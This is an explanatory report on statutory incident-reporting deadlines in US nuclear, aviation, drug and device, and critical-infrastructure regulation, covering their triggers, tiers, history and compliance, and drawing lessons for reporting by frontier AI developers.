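# Reporting deadlines in nuclear, aviation, drug and critical-infrastructure regulation as models for frontier AI

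## How a statutory reporting clock works

A reporting clock is a legal time limit for telling an authority about an event or condition, counted from a defined starting point. Regulators of hazardous industries in the United States use many such clocks. The operator of a nuclear power plant has one, four or eight hours to report a problem at the plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), depending on the type of problem. A drug company has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious side effect that the drug's label does not list. An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after a crash. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), companies that run critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure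 Security Agency (CISA), once the agency's final rule takes effect.

Legislators have begun to write similar deadlines for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define them by the amount of computation used in training. AI has little reporting practice of its own, while the older industries have had working systems for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) therefore reviewed nine such industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity.

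### The parts of a clock

The NRC's rule *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains every part a reporting clock can have. A trigger is the event, condition or belief that starts the count. For a reactor operator, the triggers include declaring an emergency, automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and serious degradation of one of the plant's safety barriers. Triggers that share a deadline form a tier. Regulators usually sort events into tiers by severity or by how soon the authority may need to act. An event that fits several of the NRC's tiers falls under the one with the shortest deadline.

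The deadline is an outer limit. Reactor operators must report "as soon as practical and in all cases" within the stated hours, so an operator who understands the problem after twenty minutes may not wait until the eighth hour. The FDA's rule has similar wording. Congress made the cyber deadline a limit on the regulator as well. Under the U.S. Code, a company must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, and the director of CISA may not require the report sooner.

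Within the deadline, the firm sends the authority an initial notification, a short report it makes before it has all the facts. After an aircraft accident, the operator gives the type of aircraft, its position, the number of people aboard, the number killed or seriously injured, and the nature of the accident "so far as is known". Commuter and charter airlines, which report mechanical failures under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Service difficulty reports*, may not withhold a report just because some of the required information is missing.

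A follow-up report gives causes, corrections and remedies. Its timing varies widely between regimes. Drug companies have 15 calendar days after receiving new information. Reactor operators must report new assessments immediately while the event is still going on, including anything about the plant's behaviour that they do not understand, and must keep a line open to the NRC if it asks. Wei and Heim suggest the same two steps for severe AI incidents, because a first report lets officials decide whether to respond while the developer continues to investigate.

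The last part is the authority that receives the report. The NRC and the FDA regulate the firms that report to them, but the NTSB has no regulatory power over airlines. Wei and Heim give this as one reason airlines and manufacturers cooperate with its investigations.

The main clocks of the four regimes are these:

| Regime | Deadline | Trigger and start of the count | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
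| Nuclear power | 1 hour | Declaration of an emergency; occurrence of an authorised departure from the plant's operating limits | NRC |
| | 4 hours | Occurrence of a required shutdown, an unplanned trip of a running reactor, or an event with a planned news release | NRC |
| | 8 hours | Occurrence of a seriously degraded or unanalysed plant condition, among others | NRC |
| Drugs | 15 calendar days | Company's first receipt of information about a serious and unexpected adverse experience | FDA |
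| Aviation: accidents | Immediately; written report within 10 days of an accident | Accident or listed serious incident | NTSB |
| Aviation: defects | 24 hours | Manufacturer's determination that a reportable defect has occurred | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| | 96 hours | End of the 24-hour period in which the aircraft operator had or detected a failure | FAA |
| Critical infrastructure | 72 hours | Company's reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | CISA |
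| | 24 hours | Payment of a ransom | CISA |

The cyber deadlines are not yet in force. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* states that only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA until the rule takes effect.

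The starting point can matter as much as the number of hours. For reactors, the NRC counts its four hours from when the event occurs. For separate sites that store spent fuel, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements for specific events and conditions* starts the four hours at discovery, which may come much later. Aircraft manufacturers have 24 hours under the Code of Federal Regulations, counted from when they have "determined" that a reportable defect exists. Charter airlines have 96 hours from the end of the reporting day, at 9 a.m., and a report due on a weekend may wait until Monday. A charter airline that has an engine failure just after 9 a.m. on a Monday can therefore lawfully report it as late as the following Monday.

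### The chain of delay

Between an event and anything that an authority does about it lie four stretches of time:

**total delay = detection lag + determination time + time to report + time until the authority acts**

Detection lag is the time between an event and the firm's first sign of it. Determination time runs from that sign until the firm concludes that the event is reportable. The firm then takes time to send the report, and the authority takes time to read it, understand it and respond.

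Suppose an intruder enters a water company's network, and staff first notice odd traffic 20 days later. They take 5 more days to conclude that the incident is reportable, then use all 3 days the law allows for the report. The authority takes another 2 days to warn other water companies. The warning goes out 30 days after the break-in, and the legal deadline governs 3 of those days. Cutting the deadline from 3 days to 1 would bring the warning forward to day 28, while halving the detection time through better monitoring would bring it forward to day 20.

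Legislators can also start the clock earlier. If the 3 days ran from the first odd traffic, the staff would have to fit both the determination and the report into them, and the warning would go out on day 25. The FDA's 15 days, for example, run from when the company first receives the information, so the company must decide within them whether a case is serious and unexpected. With an early start, however, firms must report before they know whether there is anything to report. That encourages over-reporting, the filing of reports that are of little use to the authority. If the clock starts only once the company has made its determination, the company can take months to make it and still file on time.

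A clock that starts when the event occurs would in principle also cover the delay before detection. This makes sense for events that an operator sees as they happen, such as a reactor shutdown. But the water company would have missed a 72-hour deadline of this kind more than two weeks before anyone there knew of the intruder.

When a report passes through more than one company, each company's deadline can add to the total time allowed. A distributor whose name is on a drug's label may send its reports to the company that holds the drug's approval instead of to the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the distributor has 5 calendar days to do this, and the approval holder then has 15 days from when it receives the report. A serious case can therefore lawfully take 20 days to reach the FDA.

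Reporting rules bind firms, so they usually set no deadline for the government to act on a report. CIRCIA is a partial exception because CISA must make the information in a report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it, and the U.S. Code allows the President to set a specific time requirement for this sharing. But the agencies that receive the information have no deadline for acting on it.

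### What the reports are for

How much delay is tolerable depends on how the authority plans to use the report. Reports that call for an emergency response must arrive soonest, because officials can help only while the danger lasts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires immediate reports because it may have to act at once to protect public health and safety, or may need accurate information to answer heightened public concern. The second purpose helps explain why an operator must report an event within four hours if it plans a news release about it, but has eight hours to report a serious degradation of the plant's safety barriers. Reporters will call the NRC as soon as the release is out. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) followed the same logic when it reduced the reporting of events with little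 or no safety significance and kept the reports on which the agency might have to act.

A report can also warn others who face the same danger, and how soon it must arrive depends on how fast the danger reaches them. Chris Butera of CISA, quoted by MeriTalk, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". An attacker who has broken into one company may be trying the same method on a dozen more that week, and a warning a month later would do little for them. A warning needs less detail than an investigation, but enough for the other companies to recognise the attack.

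Finding patterns takes longer. A single report of liver damage in a patient who took a new drug proves very little. The FDA needs many comparable reports before a pattern stands out, so it matters more that reports cover most cases and describe them in the same terms than that they arrive quickly. Drug companies therefore send most adverse experiences in periodic reports, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The 15-day clock applies only when a side effect is both serious and missing from the drug's label. A death from a side effect already on the label goes into the periodic report because the FDA knows of the danger, while a hospital admission for one not on the label starts the 15 days.

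Accountability, the use of reports to hold a firm responsible for harm, can wait months or years if the evidence survives, so reporting rules often come with a duty to preserve evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them, and drug companies must keep records of adverse experiences for ten years. A duty to report may also deter careless practice before any investigation begins. This could explain why Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found 10.1% fewer consumer complaints of identity theft on average under laws that require firms to report cyber incidents to a state's attorney general.

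These purposes can conflict. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. The FDA's rule eases the conflict with a disclaimer that a company's report of an adverse experience is not an admission that its drug caused it.

### What counts as reportable, and how to count it

Most triggers are events that happen at a particular time, such as a fire in flight, a shutdown or a payment. Some are near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The NTSB's list of serious incidents includes several, such as a landing on the wrong runway. Much of what an industry can learn comes from near misses, because they outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate of up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm.

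A discovered condition is a dangerous state that someone finds before any accident, such as a design defect or a plant condition that the safety analysis did not cover. Reactor operators must report a condition that could have prevented a system from shutting down the reactor or removing its heat, even if the system was never needed. They need not report the failure of a single component if a working duplicate in the same system could have done its job. Charter airlines must also report cracks or corrosion beyond the permitted maximum.

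Reporting deadlines are hard to apply to conditions, because conditions have no obvious moment of occurrence. A design error may be as old as the plant and may go undetected for decades. The NRC's immediate-notification rule covers non-emergency events only if they occurred within three years of their discovery. CIRCIA excludes most conditions, because a covered incident must involve an actual loss, disruption or unauthorised access. A company that finds a serious weakness in its own network before any intruder does therefore has no duty to report it under the Act.

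Two measures describe how well firms comply. Timeliness is the share of submitted reports that arrived within the deadline, and completeness is the share of all reportable events that firms reported at all. If an industry has 100 reportable events in a year and its firms report 50, 49 of them on time, its timeliness is 98% and its completeness is 50%. An authority can calculate timeliness from the dates in its own files, but to calculate completeness it needs an independent estimate of unreported events. For example, a 2015 study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

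A badly drafted trigger can lower completeness without affecting timeliness. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and Kesari found that companies then gave no notice even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. These companies missed no deadline because the law didn't require them to report. In the states that began requiring notice when the key was taken, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

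## Nuclear power: one-, four- and eight-hour reports

Reactor operators report most significant events to the NRC twice, first by telephone within hours and then in writing within 60 days. Section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs the calls, and section 50.73 governs the written reports. A separate rule, Part 21, covers defective equipment and applies to the companies that make it as well as the plants that use it.

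### From the control room to the Operations Center

The licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating licence, must make the call. Its control-room staff ring the NRC's Operations Center over the Emergency Notification System, a dedicated telephone line. If that line is not working, the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to use an ordinary telephone or any other method that gets the report through.

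In an emergency, the operator first notifies state and local agencies, because they decide whether people nearby should shelter or leave. The operator then calls the NRC immediately, and no later than one hour after declaring the emergency. For anything above the lowest of the four emergency classes, the operator must also switch on the Emergency Response Data System within that hour. This electronic link sends the plant's instrument readings to the NRC, so that its engineers can follow the reactor's condition without asking the control room for each figure.

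The caller states which emergency class or tier applies, then answers questions in the order given on a worksheet the NRC publishes. Operators may fill in the worksheet before calling but need not send it. The estimates in PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, a summary of an NRC paperwork notice, work out to half an hour per report.

*Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper that the NRC's senior staff official sent to the agency's commissioners, describes how the agency handles an ordinary non-emergency call. The Operations Center enters the report in an internal database, emails it to managers, technical staff and the regional office, and posts it on the NRC's public website by the next business day. Other plant owners and local journalists can therefore learn of a failed pump within a day or so.

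### Which events fall in each tier

The table gives the triggers in the current rule, each with an invented example.

| Deadline | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Declaration of an emergency class | A fire damages safety equipment and the operator declares an alert |
| | Departure from the plant's technical specifications, as the rules permit in an emergency | Operators keep a pump running beyond its permitted limits because stopping it would leave the reactor without cooling |
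| 4 hours | Start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require | Mechanics cannot repair a backup diesel generator in the time allowed |
| | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have | A valve sticks open, pressure falls and the emergency pumps inject water |
| | Unplanned trip of a running reactor | Lightning disconnects the turbine and the control rods drop into the core |
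| | Health, safety or environmental event with a planned news release or a notice to another agency | A worker dies in a fall |
| 8 hours | Serious degradation of the plant or its main safety barriers | Inspectors find a crack through a nozzle on the reactor vessel |
| | Unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | Engineers discover that one fire could cut the cables of both cooling systems |
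| | Valid start of certain safety systems | Part of the plant loses outside power and a diesel generator starts |
| | Condition that could have prevented a safety function | A plant's only high-pressure injection pump will not start |
| | Transport of a radioactively contaminated person to hospital | A worker breaks a leg and arrives in contaminated clothing |
| | Major loss of the ability to assess or communicate about an emergency | A computer failure blanks much of the control-room display |

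Technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits, state which equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it. If a diesel generator fails, as in the table, plants commonly have three days to repair it before they must shut down. The four-hour reporting period starts when operators begin the shutdown, so the call may lawfully come more than three days after the failure. The failure alone doesn't require a call if a second generator could have done the job.

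A safety system starts "validly" when it responds to a real condition in the plant, such as low water in a steam generator. A start is invalid if, for example, a technician triggers it by dropping an electrical lead during a test. The operator does not have to phone in a report of an invalid start or of a planned start during a test. A reactor trip must be reported within four hours if the nuclear chain reaction was sustaining itself when the trip occurred, and within eight hours if it was not.

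### The written report

Section 50.73 requires a licensee event report within 60 days of discovery. The operator describes the event, its cause, its implications for safety and the company's plans to prevent a recurrence. The report must also discuss any mistakes people made and any faults in the procedures they were following.

Some events require a written report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but no phone call. One example is a plant running outside its technical specifications for a week before its operators notice. Another is certain failures in which a single cause, such as a bad batch of lubricant, could have disabled equipment in two or more safety systems. The NRC added this second trigger in 2000 because the existing ones could miss a shared cause if the affected equipment belonged to different systems.

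NRC staff use the written reports to estimate how reliably safety equipment starts on demand. They also use them to count safety system failures over three years, as one measure of how well a plant is run. In 2000, utilities asked the agency to stop requiring reports of invalid, or accidental, starts. The NRC still wanted them because an accidental start is an unplanned test of the equipment, and engineers can compare its result with those of planned tests. It compromised by letting operators report most of these events in a short telephone call within the same 60 days.

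How the data are used also explains the three-year limit on reporting past events, which applies to both calls and written reports. Utilities proposed two years, the length of one refuelling cycle, but the NRC kept the limit at three to match its performance measures.

### How the NRC arrived at these hours

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The NRC's regional office learned of it at 7:45, nearly four hours later. In February 1980 the agency issued its first rule on immediate reporting. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, which accompanied Furstenau's paper, operators had to report 12 types of significant event within one hour, including an uncontrolled release of radioactivity and a plant in an uncontrolled condition. The NRC reasoned that its ability to make timely decisions about threats to the public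 depended heavily on how fast operators reported events. That is a good argument for speed, but it doesn't explain why the agency chose one hour over two, or why all 12 types needed the same limit.

The single tier lasted three years. Operators found some criteria vague, and the NRC received calls of little value to it. In August 1983 the agency clarified the list, separated emergencies from other events and dropped several categories. Non-emergency calls were then due within one or four hours, and written reports within 30 days. That scheme stayed in place, with minor changes, until the end of the century.

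In 1999 the NRC proposed simplifying its reporting rules. Emergencies and emergency departures from the technical specifications would keep the one-hour limit, all other phone reports would be due within eight hours, and written reports would be due within 60 days. The agency received 27 comment letters, including 24 from utilities that ran nuclear plants and two from their associations. Most supported the three deadlines. The utilities also argued that 60 days would let engineers finish their evaluations before writing, making the reports more complete and reducing the need for corrections.

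The remaining letter came from North Carolina, which asked the NRC to keep the four-hour deadline for reporting radioactive releases above certain limits, contaminated people sent to hospital, and events with a planned news release. The state's radiation experts advised its leaders during incidents, so a later call could delay public health decisions. The experts could in theory get the information from the utility, but the state said this was difficult during an incident unless a federal rule set a prompt deadline.

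In the final rule of October 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put back the four-hour tier. It decided each deadline by asking when it might need the information in order to act:

- One hour remained the limit for declared emergencies and for emergency departures from the technical specifications.
- Four hours applied where the agency might have to respond to public concern, or take "reasonably prompt action" such as partly activating its response plan to follow a reactor trip.
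- Eight hours applied where it might need to act within about a day, for example by sending a special inspection team.
- Sixty days applied where it needed the facts for analysis and had no immediate use for them.

Some deadlines grew longer under this test. The deadline for reporting emergency cooling discharges and required shutdowns moved from one hour to four. North Carolina kept four hours for events with a news release, but the deadline for reporting contaminated patients moved to eight. The NRC removed the separate trigger for radioactive releases because a large release would lead the operator to declare an emergency, which already had to be reported within one hour. It removed the separate triggers for fires and natural disasters that threatened the plant for the same reason.

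The test explains the order of the tiers better than the exact deadlines. A team leaving the next morning could probably prepare just as well if the plant called after ten hours instead of eight. The NRC could justify requiring plants to report a reactor trip sooner than a cracked nozzle, and to report either within the day.

Most of the argument in 2000 was about what should trigger a report. The old rule required a call whenever "any engineered safety feature" started, and each plant's own safety documents defined which systems those were. Several plants did not list their emergency diesel generators, which are among the most important safety equipment on any site. Most plants did list ventilation systems that mattered far less. The same event could therefore be reportable at one plant but not another. The NRC replaced the phrase with a fixed list of systems. Utilities objected that a system's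 importance varied with the plant's design. The agency answered that every system on the list was nearly always important, and that its start showed that something had disturbed the plant, however the owner classified it. The agency expected fewer reports overall, though more from some plants.

Utilities also wanted operators to report a condition only if it "is preventing" a safety function, instead of whenever it "could have prevented" one. The NRC refused, because a pump that is broken when it isn't needed would still fail if it were needed in an accident. The agency also refused to exempt plants from reporting the loss of their only high-pressure pump when other systems could take over.

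One letter writer asked the NRC to count the eight hours from "occurrence or discovery", because some faults go undetected for years. The agency declined to change the text because its guidelines already covered conditions that engineers must evaluate to determine whether they are reportable. Section 50.72 therefore sets no time limit for that evaluation, though Part 21 does for defective equipment.

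### Part 21: a limit on the time to decide

A factory that ships pumps with the wrong steel in their shafts may not know whether the error matters. That depends on where each plant installed the pumps and what load they would carry in an accident. Finding out takes engineering work, and a supplier has commercial reasons not to hurry.

Part 21 restricts the delay with a series of limits, which have stood in this form for decades:

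1. The firm must evaluate a deviation within 60 days of discovering it, to decide whether it could create a substantial safety hazard.
2. If the firm can't finish in 60 days, it must send the NRC an interim report by then, describing the problem and giving a date for completing the evaluation.
3. Once the evaluation shows a reportable defect, staff must inform a director or responsible officer of the company within five working days.
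4. The company must notify the NRC within two days of that officer receiving the information, and send a written report within 30 days of the same moment.

Suppose that on day 0 an engineer at the pump maker completes the form recording the wrong steel. The company must finish its evaluation or send an interim report by day 60. If it finishes on the last day, its staff have until about day 67 to tell the responsible officer. The company must then notify the NRC by day 69 and send the full written report by day 97. Most of this time is for the evaluation, and ordinary reporting clocks set no limit on that determination stage.

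Staff must inform a director or responsible officer of the finding within days, and any such person who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the NRC faces a personal civil penalty. Besides speeding up reporting, this requirement makes it hard for the company's leaders to claim later that the engineers never told them.

Suppliers often lack the information to judge a defect, since they may not know how a customer uses the part. A supplier that determines it cannot evaluate a defect must tell its customers within five working days, and the customers must then evaluate it themselves. Plants that have already reported the problem under section 50.72 or 50.73 need not report it again under Part 21.

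The rule still has two weaknesses. It treats a deviation as discovered when someone completes the document that first identifies it, so a firm that is slow to write things down delays the start of the 60 days. A firm that files an interim report also chooses its own completion date, and the rule sets no maximum. But the NRC at least learns from an interim report that a possible defect exists, and other plants can check their own pumps while the supplier continues its work.

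### What is known about compliance

There appears to be no published rate of late reporting by reactor operators, although each notice on the NRC's website gives the times of the event and the call. The NRC's regulatory analysis assumed full compliance with the existing rules, but this is a convention for estimating the cost of a new rule, not evidence of how operators behave.

PolicyRisk reports an NRC estimate of 563 telephone event reports a year, a modest number. It includes reports from fuel factories, research reactors and users of radioactive materials as well as power plants.

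Operators retract some of their reports. An engineer who has eight hours to decide and cannot rule out a reportable condition will usually call the NRC. If a later analysis shows, for example, that a suspect pump would have worked, the operator retracts the notification. These retractions reflect the over-reporting that short deadlines encourage. The NRC considered whether longer deadlines would avoid the work of making and retracting these reports, and concluded that the savings would be marginal. If that is right, calling early and correcting later adds little work.

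NRC inspectors also cite companies for late or missing reports. The agency treats such a failure as an obstacle to its oversight and normally places it at the lowest of four severity levels, which rarely brings a fine. The citations are scattered through inspection reports on single plants. Estimating the share of reportable events that operators miss would require a yearly total of citations and an estimate of how many events inspectors never examined.

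Resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the plant full-time, are a better safeguard than any of these counts. They can walk into the control room, read the operators' logs and look through the company's internal records of faults. An operator who failed to report a reactor trip would also have to hide it from them. Plants therefore probably report a high proportion of visible events, such as trips and shutdowns, though this is inferred from the inspectors' presence and access rather than measured.

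Inspectors are much less help with faults that nobody has noticed. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors were at the site, and an eight-hour reporting deadline could not help until someone discovered the damage.

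### The petition to end the non-emergency calls

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring calls about non-emergency events. Plants would still have had to call about declared emergencies and submit written reports. The main argument, according to the NRC's 2021 notice on the petition, was that plants already have procedures for telling their resident inspectors about non-emergency events, whether or not section 50.72 requires a call, so the calls tell the Operations Center what NRC staff on site already know.

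The argument has some force for a reactor trip at noon on a weekday. It is a weaker reason to end all the calls, because an inspector's knowing about an event doesn't put it in a national database or on a public website. An earlier staff paper, *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency* (Doane, 2020), recommended that the commissioners consider the petition through a rulemaking. The commissioners agreed in July 2021 but set two conditions, which Furstenau repeats. Staff were not to pursue any change that made resident inspectors, rather than the companies, gather, check and pass on information. Staff also had to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits, or if the change would unacceptably weaken the NRC's awareness of events at the plants.

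Staff published their analysis in November 2022 and sent the commissioners a draft rule in June 2024. The draft would have kept five triggers: emergency departures from the technical specifications, required shutdowns, trips of a running reactor, seriously degraded conditions and unanalysed conditions. It would have ended the calls for the other six:

- discharges of emergency cooling water
- events with a news release or a notice to another agency
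- valid starts of safety systems
- conditions that could have prevented a safety function
- contaminated people taken to hospital
- major losses of assessment or communication ability

Operators could also have sent some of the remaining reports by web portal instead of telephone. Furstenau argued that the six kinds of report were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action, or duplicated what the agency could track by other means.

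The savings were small. The NRC estimated the net benefit at $8.1 million before discounting, over 1,431 reactor-years of remaining operation. Discounted at 7% a year, it was $3.7 million, with a 90% chance of being between $1.6 million and $6.1 million. The largest source of uncertainty was the number of reports plants would otherwise have made. Before set-up costs and discounting, the industry's share was $4.0 million, or about $2,800 per reactor per year. The NRC expected to save $5.1 million itself because its staff would process fewer reports.

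The same analysis considered keeping the calls but allowing more time for them. The agency expected little saving, because operators would still have to prepare each report and NRC staff would still have to read it. On these figures, the burden comes mainly from the number of reportable events, and a longer deadline would hardly reduce it.

Some NRC staff opposed the draft. Furstenau records a formal objection on four grounds: ending the calls would make the agency less open; it would shift work to resident inspectors, which the commissioners had forbidden; the analysis had not shown that the NRC could stay informed without relying on those inspectors; and the draft had not fully considered new reactor designs. A second staff member proposed keeping the calls about emergency cooling, safety systems and safety functions, but extending the eight-hour limit. That proposal would also have kept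 the reports of lost communications, or at least required more talks with the states, which depend on the communication systems to protect the public.

If a plant's only high-pressure pump will not start, the current rule requires its operator to call within eight hours. Specialists at headquarters read the report, and the public can see it on the next business day. Under the draft, the resident inspector would learn of the failure during normal work, but headquarters and the public might wait up to 60 days for the written report. Furstenau conceded that they would hear of some events later, but maintained that inspections and written reports would keep the agency well enough informed and that inspectors would take on no new duties.

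The two sides differ over whether anyone at headquarters needs to know about that pump on the same day. In 2000 the NRC put such failures in the eight-hour tier because it might have to act within about a day. By 2024 its senior staff no longer believed it would need to act that quickly. A record of how often eight-hour reports had led to action within a day would settle much of the dispute. The published savings are not relevant to that question. The dissenters had good reason to say that relying on inspectors is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' first condition.

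The draft's removal of the news-release trigger is harder to justify, because a plant's announcement creates the same demand for answers from the NRC now as it did in 2000. Commenters also told the NRC that Connecticut and Vermont might require the reports themselves if the federal rule dropped them. The agency's estimate therefore assumed that Connecticut's Millstone plant would still make every report and save nothing.

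### The proposal of 2026 and the rules for new reactors

The commissioners appear never to have voted on the 2024 draft. The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2024 Commission Papers*, a list of their decisions last updated in June 2026, has no entry for it. The work became part of a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, which President Trump ordered in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that by February 2026 the agency had closed the separate file on non-emergency reports and merged the work into a broad rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight.

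The White House received the merged proposal for review on 17 July 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors. The NRC had announced it by 11 September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists the main changes, which would "update" the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, clarify and update the reporting of defects, and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The summary does not specify which calls would end, so the six triggers in the 2024 draft are only a guide to the NRC's thinking. The public has 30 days to comment after publication. In 2024 staff had planned to allow 60 days for the reporting changes alone.

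In February the agency expected to publish the final rule in November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which uses the NRC's dates as of 1 September, puts publication of the proposed rule on 14 September 2026 and of the final rule on 31 March 2027. On that schedule, the one-, four- and eight-hour tiers will still be in force at the end of 2026.

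Some new reactors will fall outside section 50.72, which covers plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations. On 30 March 2026 the agency published Part 53, a third licensing route meant for advanced designs. Several triggers in section 50.72 name equipment found in today's water-cooled plants, such as auxiliary feedwater and containment spray. A reactor cooled by molten salt may have neither, so it could have a serious fault without starting any system on the list. The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 had its own section on immediate notification, which broadly kept the tiered calls and adapted the triggers to other designs. Regulators have little operating experience with advanced reactors to help them choose those triggers. The NRC left these reactors out of its 2024 cost estimates partly because its forecasts of future reports were based on the record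 of large water-cooled plants.

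## Drugs and medical devices: the 15-day report and its relatives

Drug companies rarely see the harm their products do, whereas reactor operators usually see a trip or a leak themselves. The harm happens in homes and hospitals, and companies depend on doctors and patients to tell them about it. The FDA's 15-day reporting deadline for serious and unexpected adverse experiences therefore starts when the company learns of them.

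An adverse experience is broader than a side effect. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations includes overdoses, drug abuse, withdrawal symptoms and the failure of a drug to work, "whether or not considered drug related". Companies must review reports from anywhere in the world, including cases in medical journals. If a patient takes a new allergy tablet and has a heart attack the next day, the company must report it even if its doctors are sure the tablet was harmless. But if the event occurs in a study of a drug already on sale, the company must file a 15-day report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

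### When an experience is serious and unexpected

"Serious" refers to the outcome. An experience is serious if the patient dies, faces an immediate risk of death, enters hospital or stays there longer, suffers a persistent or significant disability, or has a baby with a birth defect. Company doctors may add other important events that could have led to one of these outcomes without treatment, such as convulsions that did not put the patient in hospital. "Severe" describes intensity, so a severe event may not be serious. The FDA's *Expedited Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1997) gives a severe headache as an example of an event with little medical significance.

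Whoever first reports a case decides whether it was life-threatening, even if that person is a frightened relative. Five commenters objected in the 1990s, and some wanted only health professionals to decide. The FDA refused because its form shows who made the report, so its reviewers can take that into account.

A reaction is "unexpected" if the drug's label doesn't list it, even if any pharmacologist could have predicted it. A more severe or more specific form of a listed reaction is also unexpected. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. The deadline therefore depends on the company's own label, and once the company adds a reaction to it, the 15-day deadline no longer applies to later cases.

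Most other experiences go into the periodic reports. A quarterly report is due within 30 days after the quarter ends, and an annual one within 60 days after the anniversary of the drug's approval. A known reaction to a new drug can therefore take four months to reach the FDA, and one to an older drug can take 14 months. Each periodic report also analyzes the 15-day reports from the same period and lists what the company has done about them, such as changing the label. Companies need not include cases from foreign sales, journals or studies unless they filed 15-day reports on those cases.

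### One case, from the doctor's call to the database

Suppose the FDA approved a new blood-pressure tablet on 1 February 2025, with a label that mentions raised liver enzymes. On 20 February 2026, a 61-year-old man who has taken it for three weeks goes into hospital with liver failure. His doctor phones the company ten days later, on Monday 2 March. The company now has 15 days, until 17 March, to report the case to the FDA.

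The person who answers the phone records the date and the details. The call provides all four things that the FDA, discussing clinical trials in 1997, listed as the minimum for a first report: an identifiable patient, a suspected drug, an identifiable reporter, and an event that the company can recognise as serious and unexpected.

The next morning, a company physician classifies the case as serious, because the man is in hospital, and unexpected, because liver failure goes well beyond raised enzymes. She suspects his drinking is to blame but must report the case anyway. She asks the hospital for his blood tests and a biopsy result.

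By Friday 13 March the hospital has not replied, and the company sends what it has. The FDA's *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014) requires it to report electronically. The report gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose and dates of treatment, the lot number, and whether he improved after he stopped taking the tablets. It identifies him by a code but names the doctor. It also gives the date the company received the information, so the FDA can check whether the company met the deadline. The FDA learns of the reaction 21 days after it happened, and 11 of those days count toward the company's 15-day limit.

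The FDA adds the case to its collection of drug reports, which it now displays on a public dashboard. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*, an analysis of that dashboard, counted 32.8 million reports on 11 March 2026, including 2.9 million that involved a death. If the FDA finds similar cases, it investigates further before deciding whether to warn doctors, change the label or, rarely, take the drug off the market.

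The hospital sends the biopsy result on 30 March. The company then has another 15 calendar days, until 14 April, to submit a follow-up report under the same case number, so that the FDA doesn't count one patient twice. If the hospital had never answered, the company would have had to keep a record of its attempts to get the result.

If the label had already listed liver failure, the company could have held the case for its next quarterly report. The quarter ran from 1 February to 30 April, so the report would have been due on 30 May instead of 17 March.

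### Clinical trials and medical devices

Drugs in clinical trials have a faster tier, and devices have a slower one with an exception for urgent cases.

| Product | Deadline | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in a clinical trial | 7 calendar days | Unexpected death or life-threatening experience |
| | 15 calendar days | Other serious and unexpected experience that the drug may have caused |
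| Marketed drug | 15 calendar days | Serious and unexpected experience |
| | Every quarter for three years, then every year | Most other adverse experiences |
| Medical device | 5 working days | Event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health |
| | 30 days | Death, serious injury or malfunction |

Marketed drugs have no seven-day tier, so an unexpected death has the same 15-day deadline as an unexpected hospitalization. The shorter deadline for trials makes some sense, because one death among 200 trial patients is stronger evidence about a drug than one among two million customers, and doctors may be about to give the next trial patient a dose. The 1997 rule also required the sponsor, the company or institution running the trial, to send its written reports to the FDA and every participating investigator. Doctors giving the drug in a trial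 therefore get a warning, while a 15-day report on a marketed drug goes only to the agency.

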